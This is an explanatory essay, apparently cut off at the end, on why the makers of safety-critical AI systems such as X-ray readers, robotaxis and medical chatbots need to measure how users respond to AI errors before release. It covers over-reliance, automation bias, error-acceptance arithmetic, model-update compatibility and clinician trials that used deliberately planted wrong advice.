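# Assessing how AI errors affect users before deployment in safety-critical systems

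## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help doctors read scans, help crews monitor aircraft, and drive cars. All of them make mistakes. A person is often in a position to catch a mistake before it causes an injury, but may instead act on it or never notice it. Research on how people respond to faulty automation first concentrated on the cockpit and later spread to medicine, driving and chatbots. This research is relevant to deciding how much the makers of an AI system must know about how users respond to its mistakes before they release it.

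In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) argue that self-driving cars that tell passengers what they are doing and why "cannot be deployed safely or ethically" unless people understand the consequences of errors in those explanations. Their statement is about cars, but two sentences earlier they treat cars as an example of safety-critical systems in general. The broader claim, which also covers wrong outputs, is that a safety-critical AI system cannot be deployed safely or ethically until its makers know how its errors affect users.

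The sentence appears in the paper's introduction as a reason for doing the study, but the study did not test it. Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people videos of a simulated car that drove correctly while giving right or wrong explanations, and asked them for ratings. Such an experiment can show that wrong explanations change what people think of a car, but not that releasing a car without such an experiment would be dangerous, let alone unethical.

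The only work they cite in support is *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021), a review of academic and industry writing on the ethics of self-driving cars. Martinho and colleagues read 238 academic articles and 86 documents from 29 companies with permits to test such cars in California, and sorted the companies' statements under 21 ethical issues. More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue. Over half of the academic articles mentioned the trolley problem, the puzzle of whom to sacrifice when someone must die. Explainability is one of the 21 issues, well down the list, and the review contains nothing on wrong explanations or how passengers respond to them. The closest it comes is in a discussion of human control, where Martinho and colleagues call humans "poor fallback systems" because, as a system grows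 more reliable, its operator loses track of what is going on and becomes less likely to take over. This is relevant to the broad claim because it concerns users' responses, but it doesn't support the narrow claim about explanations.

Kaufman (2025) repeated the sentence word for word in his doctoral dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, again with one citation. The claim may still be true, but because the citation is weak, support for it has to come from elsewhere.

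### The terms

Two examples help to explain the terms. The first is a hypothetical hospital program that reads chest X-rays and tells an emergency doctor whether a lung has collapsed. The second is real and comes from a private test track. According to Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026), a robotaxi from the company Motional kept stopping as it approached a cyclist. The safety driver, who sits in the car during tests, thought the car had recognised the cyclist and was braking for them. In fact, the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, was failing to detect the cyclist and had picked a path that would have ended in a collision. Emergency braking stopped the car when it was already too close. The failure came to light because researchers from Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had added CW-Net, a module that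 translates the planner's reasoning into concepts such as "near cyclist".

Both systems are safety-critical. *Safety Critical Systems* (Knight, 2002) applies the term to systems whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or environmental damage, and its examples include medical devices and flight control. For AI that works through people, the definition has to cover misuse as well as failure. The X-ray program may look for collapsed lungs exactly as designed and still contribute to a death if the doctor takes "no collapse found" to mean that the patient is well.

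A user is someone who acts on the system's output, supervises the system or rides with it, such as a doctor, a safety driver or a robotaxi passenger. Affected persons, such as patients and cyclists, bear much of the risk but usually have no contact with the system. The risk table that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows to makers of medical devices covers both groups. Each row lists a user's task, a possible mistake in carrying it out, the potential harm to the patient or operator, and the severity of that harm.

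An output error is a wrong prediction, recommendation or action, such as when an X-ray program misses a collapsed lung or a car's planner chooses a path that would hit a cyclist. An explanation error is a wrong statement by the system about what it is doing or why, and it can occur even when the output is correct. Kaufman and colleagues used the case of a car that brakes for a pedestrian but announces that it is braking because a cyclist is crossing. The announcement gives the correct action but the wrong reason. If the car announces that it is merging right when it is only slowing down, both the action and the reason are wrong.

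A passenger can spot mistakes like these by looking out of the window. A false explanation would have been harder to spot in the test-track case. If the robotaxi had announced that it had seen the cyclist and planned to stop, the driver would have looked up, seen a cyclist, felt the brakes and believed the false announcement because it matched everything in view. A faithful explanation reports what actually caused the output. CW-Net was designed to ensure this by making the planner reach its final decision only through the concepts that the module displays.

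Trust is a state of mind, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of the other party. They list saving time and reducing workload among the other influences on reliance. For example, a doctor at the end of a night shift may have little faith in the X-ray program but follow it anyway because checking takes time. A questionnaire about how comfortable people feel with a system therefore doesn't show what they would do with it.

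Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, as when a doctor sends a patient home because the program missed the collapsed lung. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct one, as when a doctor dismisses a correct alarm, and it may leave the patient just as badly off. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, a doctor who accepts every output is not relying appropriately, even on a program that is right 99 times in 100.

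Someone who supervises a machine often accepts its output by doing nothing. The safety driver on the test track accepted the car's wrong plan by leaving the car in control, not by following advice.

Some researchers use "over-reliance" more broadly. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, include handing a decision to a system that should not be making it. The narrow sense has the advantage of being countable. The error acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that users act on, so if doctors see 20 wrong readings and act on 12, their rate is 60%.

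Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence. It is a possible cause of over-reliance, but a single accepted error does not prove it, since a doctor who accepts a program's misreading of an X-ray may have studied the image carefully and made the same mistake. The EU AI Act also uses the term. Its text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context, which also produce the bias.

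### The argument in five premises

Kaufman and colleagues do not spell out how one gets from the existence of errors to a condition on deployment. The broad claim needs something like these five premises:

1. How much harm an error does depends on how users respond to it.
2. Nobody can read that response off the system's accuracy.
3. Wrong explanations have effects of their own, apart from those of wrong outputs.
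4. Makers can measure users' responses well enough before release.
5. Exposing people to a hazard that one could have measured, and did not, is unsafe or wrong.

The premise that harm depends on the user's response is almost trivially true of the X-ray program, which cannot act on a patient directly. It is less obviously true of a driverless robotaxi, where a passenger may have no time to respond to a bad turn. The premise therefore holds to different degrees in different systems, and it matters most where a person decides how to act on the system's output.

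Some invented numbers show why accuracy might be a poor guide. Suppose one X-ray program misreads 2% of images and doctors accept 80% of its misreadings. In 1,000 images, 16 errors get through. A second program misreads 4% of images but displays its results in a way that leads doctors to accept only 25% of its misreadings, so 10 errors get through, fewer than with the more accurate program. Only experiments can settle whether real systems differ this much in how often people accept their mistakes.

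There is evidence that a system's own scores can be a very poor guide to what people achieve with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios at home, some with a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) and some with whatever they would normally use. Alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the group without an assigned chatbot did better than those using one. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, while the people using it scored below 20%.

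Part of this gap is unrelated to how people respond to errors. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, users' first messages left out information the model needed. More relevant to the premise, 34.0% of the conditions that the chatbots suggested in conversation were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that users finally wrote down, so users were barely sorting good suggestions from bad ones. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the gap may have narrowed with newer ones, but judging by these results, we couldn't tell from exam scores whether it had.

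The premise about explanations is included because the original claim is only about explanations. If users ignored a car's explanations, its makers could leave the wrong ones uncorrected and focus on the driving. Kaufman and colleagues have some evidence that users don't ignore them. People in their experiment thought less of the car's driving when its explanations were wrong, although the driving was identical. A persuasive explanation could also lead a user to accept a wrong output they would otherwise have questioned. If the premise is false, the requirement would cover only output errors.

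A duty to know how users will respond to AI errors makes sense only if makers can measure those responses before release. Ibrahim and colleagues see gaps in the existing methods when they are applied to LLMs. An LLM's reply may be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and then it is unclear what would count as accepting an error. Kaufman and colleagues caution that what people said after watching a video in their study may not match what they would do in a moving car. They could not check this on real roads without putting participants at risk. How much precision "well enough" requires in this premise depends on what the measurement is for.

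Only the last premise is a moral one. It covers both the level of risk ("unsafe") and someone's conduct ("wrong"), which Kaufman and colleagues join in the phrase "safely or ethically". A company that skips every test and happens to release a harmless product has perhaps done nothing unsafe, but many people would still say that it acted wrongly. Experiments on users can't show whether those people are right.

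### Three strengths of the requirement

Someone could accept all five premises and still disagree about what they demand, because the conclusion comes in different strengths.

The strongest version of the claim is a ban on deploying a system without knowing how its errors affect users. Taken literally, this is what Kaufman and colleagues wrote. Their practical advice is a little softer and concerns accuracy more than knowledge of effects. They say makers should deploy explanation systems "with confidence in their accuracy or potentially not at all". Bean and colleagues likewise recommend systematic testing with human users before any public release in healthcare, but they don't call release without it unethical. Under a ban, the X-ray program could not be used on patients until its makers had shown doctors a set of wrong readings and recorded what the doctors did. Even a ban needs some threshold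 for what counts as knowing, since no test will cover every doctor on every shift.

A proportionate requirement calls for more knowledge where the possible harm is greater. Regulators already use similar language. The FDA's (2026) final guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, offers a "risk-based framework" for deciding how much manufacturers should submit about how people use a device. The European Commission's text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to equip human overseers "as appropriate and proportionate", although equipping people to oversee a system is different from measuring how they respond to its errors. Under a proportionate requirement, a program that flags collapsed lungs would need thorough testing with doctors, while one that sorts routine follow-up images into a reading order might need very little. Someone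 has to judge the possible harm in advance, allowing for what users might do.

The weakest form of the claim allows a system into use before its makers know how its errors affect users, provided they watch it closely. Road testing of self-driving cars has worked somewhat like this. When Martinho and colleagues checked California's register in June 2020, 66 companies had permits to test with a driver in the car, two had permits to test without one, and none had a permit for deployment. Real use may reveal behaviour that no simulator does, but it puts patients and cyclists at risk while the makers learn. The approach therefore depends on how quickly the makers notice trouble and whether they can then withdraw the system. The X-ray program might start in a single hospital, where a second doctor would reread every image within the hour and the trial would end if missed diagnoses reached a limit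 set beforehand.

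## How an AI error becomes harm through its user

### From a wrong output to an injury

Suppose the hypothetical X-ray program misses a collapsed lung at two in the morning. Several more things have to happen before the patient comes to harm. First, someone has to see the wrong result. The emergency doctor may or may not notice a problem, and she then accepts the result or overrules it. If she accepts it, a colleague, such as a radiologist who rereads the night's images at eight, may still catch the mistake. If no one does, the lung goes untreated, and the patient may get worse or recover anyway.

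Only some errors lead to harm, because some are caught and some patients escape injury. In an invented example, the program misses 50 collapsed lungs in a year. Doctors see all 50 results and accept 40, radiologists catch 30 of those in the morning, and two of the ten remaining patients suffer lasting injury. If doctors accepted only 10 of the 50 and the later rates stayed the same, the expected number of injuries would fall from two a year to one every two years, with no change to the program. In practice the steps affect one another, because a doctor who knows that a radiologist will reread everything may look less closely.

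In a car, there is less opportunity to correct an AI error before it causes harm. On Motional's test track, emergency braking was the only safeguard against the planner's error causing a collision with the cyclist.

Bean and colleagues traced a similar chain in real conversations in a chatbot study published in *Nature Medicine*. Given the full written scenario, the models almost always named a relevant condition. In conversation with people, GPT-4o did so in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, partly because people left out symptoms. Roughly half of those correct suggestions then didn't appear in people's final answers. This loss was at least as large as the drop between the written scenarios and the conversations.

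Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Some participants did steer the conversation away from a chatbot's mistake, so lay users can catch errors at least sometimes.

Bean and colleagues also had an LLM play the patient, with the same scenarios and chatbots, as a cheaper way to predict how people would fare. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and their success on a given scenario was unrelated to people's success on it. Their success at choosing between staying at home, seeing a doctor and calling an ambulance was only weakly related to people's.

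The chatbots' exam scores also failed to predict how well people did when using them. The premise that users' responses can't be predicted from a system's accuracy therefore looks strong for chatbots, or at least for the 2024 models in this study. However, participants worked from written scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully.

### Four outcomes of taking advice

To tell whether the AI caused a wrong decision or the user would have made the same mistake alone, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask users to decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. When a question has two possible answers, the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the user and the AI agree at the outset. The other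 four are the outcomes of taking or refusing advice:

| User's first decision | AI's advice | User's final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Incorrect self-reliance is another term for under-reliance. Cases of agreement are left out because we can't tell from them whether the user relied on the program. When the doctor reads an X-ray as clear and the program then displays "no collapse found", she sends the patient home. She would have done the same whether she relied on the program or on her own eyes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases for the same reason. A hospital whose records show doctors agreeing with the program 95% of the time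 can't tell from that figure whether the doctors read X-rays well or have stopped reading them.

This makes over-reliance in the table narrower than the error acceptance rate, which counts every wrong output that users act on. In the earlier example, doctors saw 20 wrong readings and acted on 12. Suppose that in five of those 12 cases the doctor had already made the same mistake before seeing the program's reading. The error acceptance rate is still 60%, and all 12 patients are at risk. But the program changed a doctor's mind for the worse in only seven of the 15 cases where the doctor had started out right, so over-reliance is 47%. The error acceptance rate is useful for estimating how many wrong decisions to expect, while over-reliance measures the program's effect on doctors' judgement.

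Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The program that advised them was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. In the group that saw the advice without any explanation, participants who started out right and then received wrong advice switched to it 28% of the time. Those who started out wrong and received correct advice switched to it 30% of the time, so participants hardly distinguished good advice from bad. A doctor might do better, because she knows far more about lungs than these participants knew about fake reviews.

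The pattern of a system's errors can matter as well as their number. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with the help of AI. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. With the dengue-heavy version, people were worse at judging when to rely on the advice, while with the balanced version their judgement improved over time. A single accuracy figure would not show which diseases a program tends to over-diagnose or how users respond to that tendency.

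### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People who supervise a machine often make no first decision. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why they tend to miss the machine's errors. Her examples came from process plants and flight decks, where designers had automated normal operation and left the operator to watch for trouble. Earlier experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

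An operator who does notice a fault may be poorly prepared to deal with it. Manual skills and knowledge of how the process behaves both fade without practice, and classroom teaching is a weak substitute for using that knowledge. Bainbridge pointed out that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a machine in a hurry lacks that awareness. Automatic control may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem, where the loop is the cycle of observing a process and acting on it.

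If a company automated a decision because people were bad at it, the operator also has no good basis for deciding which of the machine's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions an "impossible task". Her paper is over forty years old and reports no experiment of its own, but most of its argument rests on the limits of human attention and memory, which apply equally to a safety driver in a robotaxi.

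People can also rely on a system too little. After seeing it make a mistake, they may stop using it even though it performs better than they do, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Suppose a doctor working alone misreads 10% of X-rays and a program misreads 5%. If one obvious error leads her to ignore the program from then on, she will misread 100 of the next 1,000 X-rays, compared with 50 if she had always followed it.

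Bainbridge expected that if designers tried to keep operators alert by having the computer fail more often, the operators would stop trusting it. She also described a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Bean and colleagues similarly think that occasional factual errors could lead people to disregard a medical chatbot's advice.

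People sometimes reject machines for reasons other than seeing them fail. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She attributed this to the importance of skill to the people doing the job. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also lists people's belief in their own ability as a reason they refuse AI advice. A maker that treats every rejection as a reaction to errors may try to fix the wrong thing.

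### Counting wrong decisions

Because users can go wrong by accepting bad outputs or by rejecting good ones, a fair count has to include both. Let N be the number of cases, e the AI's error rate, a the error acceptance rate and r the rate at which users wrongly reject correct outputs. The AI produces N·e wrong outputs, and users act on a share a of them. It produces N(1 − e) correct outputs, and users reject a share r of those. So:

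Wrong decisions = N[e·a + (1 − e)·r]

The formula assumes a question with two possible answers, such as whether a lung has collapsed, so that rejecting a wrong output always leads to the right decision. Here it is for two invented systems and 1,000 cases each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 10% |
| Error acceptance rate (a) | 80% | 20% |
| Rate of rejecting correct outputs (r) | 2% | 10% |
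| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 20 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 19 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions | 59 | 110 |

A ranks as safer than B when we count both the wrong outputs users accept and the correct ones they reject, because B's users are suspicious of everything and reject 90 correct results. Counting only accepted errors makes B look twice as safe as A. A maker that reported only how rarely users accept wrong outputs could therefore mislead readers.

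The full count gives equal weight to all wrong decisions, but they are seldom equally harmful. If accepting a wrong output sends a patient home with a collapsed lung, while rejecting a correct one leads to a needless second scan, the first mistake should carry more weight. With these numbers, B becomes the safer system once an accepted error does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Both rankings require a and r, which depend on more than the software.

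The table also shows that the users of both systems add more mistakes than they prevent. System A on its own would make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, but with its users the total is 59, because they rescue ten cases by rejecting wrong outputs and spoil 19 by rejecting correct ones. In general, giving a person the final decision reduces mistakes only if e(1 − a), the share of cases that users rescue, is larger than (1 − e)r, the share that they spoil. System B's users rescue 80 cases and spoil 90.

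Real teams of people and AI often fall short in the same way. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It reports differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. By convention, half a standard deviation is a medium-sized difference. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

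An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a shortfall of 0.23. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case from that analysis in which people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Per 100 decisions, those people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

These averages are of little use for judging any particular hospital program, because the pooled experiments measured things as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality, and their results varied enormously. Only a minority tested the AI alone, and those may not be typical of the rest. Still, the shortfall appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies, one of which used much more capable AI. This supports the premise that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when people use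 it. The averages don't show how much of the shortfall comes from users accepting the AI's errors and how much from users rejecting its good advice. Trials with clinicians, some of which deliberately show doctors wrong advice, can separate the two.

### When a better model makes a worse team

Someone who works with a system for months learns where it tends to fail. An update can make that knowledge useless, or even harmful, while improving the system's accuracy.

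In a hypothetical example, a doctor uses an AI program to help her read 100 X-rays. Version 1 of the program is right on 80 and wrong on 20, and the 20 are easy to recognise because the patients were lying down. The doctor has learned to accept the program's answers on the 80 and to read the other 20 herself, getting 90% of them right. Together they get 80 + 18 = 98 right. Version 2 is right on 90, including all 20 that version 1 got wrong, but it makes 10 new errors among the other 80. The doctor keeps her old habits, so she accepts the 10 new errors and still reads the 20 herself. The team now gets only 70 + 18 = 88 right, although the program's own score has risen from 80 to 90.

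In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) measured this problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. In the example, the score is 70/80, or 87.5%, so the new version gets wrong one in eight of the cases where the doctor could safely rely on the old one. The score treats all new errors alike. Bansal and colleagues also defined a looser test for individual users, which an update passes if it introduces no new errors in the cases where a given user trusts the system.

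In a test of the idea, paid online workers played a game about spotting defective objects. In each of 150 rounds, the player could accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin or work out the correct answer for no pay. Accepting a correct recommendation earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would on average have earned nothing. The only way to make money was to learn which kind of object Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

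After 75 rounds, Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced new ones, they earned less than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors.

The players' scores settled again as they learned. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which a team's performance drops after an update and gradually returns to its earlier level, and warns of safety risks until it recovers. Recovery could take much longer in a hospital than in the game, because Marvin's players found out after every round whether they had been right, while a doctor may learn of a missed diagnosis days later or never. In the example, a doctor who could recognise the ten new errors and read those X-rays herself with her usual 90% accuracy would raise the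 team's score to 99, better than before the update.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how well ordinary retraining at the time kept models compatible with their predecessors. They trained simple models on 200 examples, then retrained them on 5,000. For one model that predicted deaths in hospital, a standard measure of performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning the retrained model got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility considerably with little loss of performance, but further gains brought larger losses.

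Those were small models by present standards, but LLM updates also introduce new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of several small open models. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, depending on the model, and each newer version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. No single warning sign reliably predicted which answers would become wrong. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) covers larger models, including three versions of GPT-4o. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but performance fell in 22.9% of the cases examined, and the larger falls mostly concerned requirements that the user's instructions had left unstated. Both studies show that updates introduce errors, but neither involved people using the models,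 so they don't show that those errors harm teams.

An update can raise an AI system's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some users. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical skin specialist who mainly treats facial moles. An update raises her program's accuracy from 70% to 90% on moles overall but lowers it to 60% on facial moles. If she notices the drop, she may stop trusting the program even where it has improved. If she doesn't, she will keep following advice that has become worse for her patients. A developer that has tested version 1 with users therefore can't assume that the results hold for version 2, which is one reason medical regulators' rules on algorithm updates matter.

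### Whether enough accuracy or autonomy removes the problem

One could object that users' responses to AI errors will matter only until the systems improve. Those responses may seem too unimportant to study when the X-ray program is right 999 times in 1,000, or when a car drives itself with nobody at the wheel.

Users can't accept more wrong outputs than the system produces, so at an error rate of 0.1%, they will accept at most one wrong output in 1,000 cases. A hospital that can tolerate this doesn't need to know the error acceptance rate, but it does need to know how often doctors reject correct results. If they reject 2%, as with system A, they will make about 20 wrong decisions in 1,000 cases, while the system makes one error. As the system becomes more accurate, a larger share of the remaining mistakes comes from users rejecting its correct results.

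A defender of the objection could answer that doctors should then always follow the program. Schemmer and colleagues accept this when a system's errors are random and nobody can detect them. In that case, people do best by always following whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the system. Where errors have a pattern, as with the X-rays of patients lying down, a doctor who spots it can do better than either the doctor or the program would alone. Telling doctors to follow the program also works only if they do so, which a hospital would have to check.

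Accuracy also changes how people behave. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI examined résumés less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. So the error acceptance rate may rise as the error rate falls. If a program's error rate drops from 10% to 5% while doctors' acceptance of its errors climbs from 30% to 80%, accepted errors rise from 30 to 40 per 1,000 cases. The effect may be weaker in a hospital, where a mistake can kill a patient. But Bainbridge expected much the same of industrial operators and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

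The objection is stronger for full autonomy. Bainbridge herself held that only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that unfolds within seconds. If such a response is impossible and the failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. When a driverless car turns into the path of a truck, the passenger's opinion of the car doesn't affect the outcome. The car's makers would learn more by measuring how often it makes such turns.

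Even a driverless car can fail slowly enough for people to respond. It may stop in a live traffic lane, where the passengers' safety depends largely on whether they stay inside or step out among moving cars. If the company has remote staff who assist the car, they may also have time to accept or correct its plan. The car's makers need to identify which failures leave people time to act, and then find out how people respond to them.

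## What wrong AI advice does to clinicians' decisions

Doctors should be the users most likely to catch AI errors reliably, because they have years of training and usually have more time to question an output than a passenger in a swerving car. Several research teams have tested this with error injection, in which they deliberately show people wrong outputs and measure how they respond.

### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

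In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to measure how far doctors follow a chatbot's mistakes. They specified their analysis before the trial started, which made it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. They then recruited 44 doctors from medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

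Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had produced a recommendation for each patient, and the doctors could choose whether to consult it. Half of the doctors had access to recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

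*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

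The effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, and the planted errors can't have misled the rest.

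Only part of the gap is damage from bad advice. Every group in the trial worked with ChatGPT, so on the flawed cases Qazi and colleagues compared doctors who had bad advice with doctors who had good advice. Suppose a doctor would score 80% alone, 90% with a correct recommendation and 65% with a wrong one. The gap is 25 points, but the wrong recommendation lowered her score by only 15. The other 10 are the improvement she would have gained from a correct one. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know both figures. Studies with an unaided baseline do find damage. In a *JAMA* study that McKnight's Senior Living reported, biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points.

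The trial was also small, with 22 doctors in each group and six invented patients. The model's age matters less than in most chatbot studies because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the trial measured how doctors respond to mistakes. In a 2026 preprint, researchers took the same approach and gave 225 physicians deliberately harmful advice.

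### Automation bias or ordinary bad advice

Qazi and colleagues blamed the lower scores on automation bias. In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the scores don't establish this, because wrong information misleads people whoever supplies it. Doctors will also tend to do worse after reading a confident but mistaken note from a senior colleague than after reading a correct one, and that isn't automation bias. Both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT, so comparing them can't show whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine.

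Researchers could use a different control group to test whether doctors favour machines as such. They would show every doctor the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. If doctors do favour machines, those who think the advice came from AI should follow it more often.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already run this comparison on chest X-rays in *Do as AI say*. Their participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients with written advice, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

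Doctors performed much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, whichever source it was attributed to. Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. The supposed source made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for short written advice about an image, but it may not hold everywhere. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials but gave only correct advice, and doctors were more accurate when they believed the advice came from AI. Perhaps doctors favour AI advice until they notice the AI make a mistake, but neither experiment tested that.

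Gaube and colleagues also found that radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but wrong advice harmed their diagnoses just as much whether or not they thought it came from AI. A maker that surveyed them about the advice's quality would have overestimated how careful they were with AI advice.

Individual doctors differed widely in how they handled wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% gave the right one both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so chance must account for some of this spread. But none of the characteristics Gaube and colleagues measured, including experience, predicted which doctors would follow wrong advice, so a hospital couldn't have used them to identify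 the resistant doctors.

The harm from wrong advice also depended on the X-ray. Doctors did much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice when the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where they often overlook things. If the hypothetical X-ray program tends to miss small collapsed lungs at the top of the chest, it will fail on images where doctors are also a weak backup.

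As in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, no group worked unaided, so some doctors who gave a wrong diagnosis might have done so without any advice. Recording each doctor's decision before and after the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues do, would separate these doctors from those the advice misled. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, recorded both decisions in a survey of 372 Danish primary care physicians. They presented the same diagnostic signal to some doctors as an AI prediction and to others as the result of an ordinary dipstick test. The missing experiment would replace the dipstick with a human colleague and make some of the signals wrong.

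Even if wrong advice misleads doctors whatever its source, there are reasons to place a special requirement on AI. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas a program can display its answer before they have formed a view. A program can also repeat its mistake in every hospital that has installed it, while a mistaken colleague affects patients at only one. Its makers need to know how many wrong outputs doctors will act on, whether or not automation bias is the right name for the cause.

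The name matters more for the remedy, because calling the problem excessive faith in machines suggests telling doctors to distrust them. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu warn against uniform scepticism, and the count of wrong decisions in the previous section supports them. System A made 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and its users accepted 40 of them. A warning that halved this number would prevent 20 wrong decisions. But if it also led doctors to reject 20 more of the system's 950 correct outputs, raising the rejection rate from 2% to about 4%, the benefit would be gone. Doctors need a way to tell which outputs to doubt, and that is much harder to teach than doubt in general.

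### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors who work with an AI system for months might discover its errors by seeing how their patients do. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 doctors.

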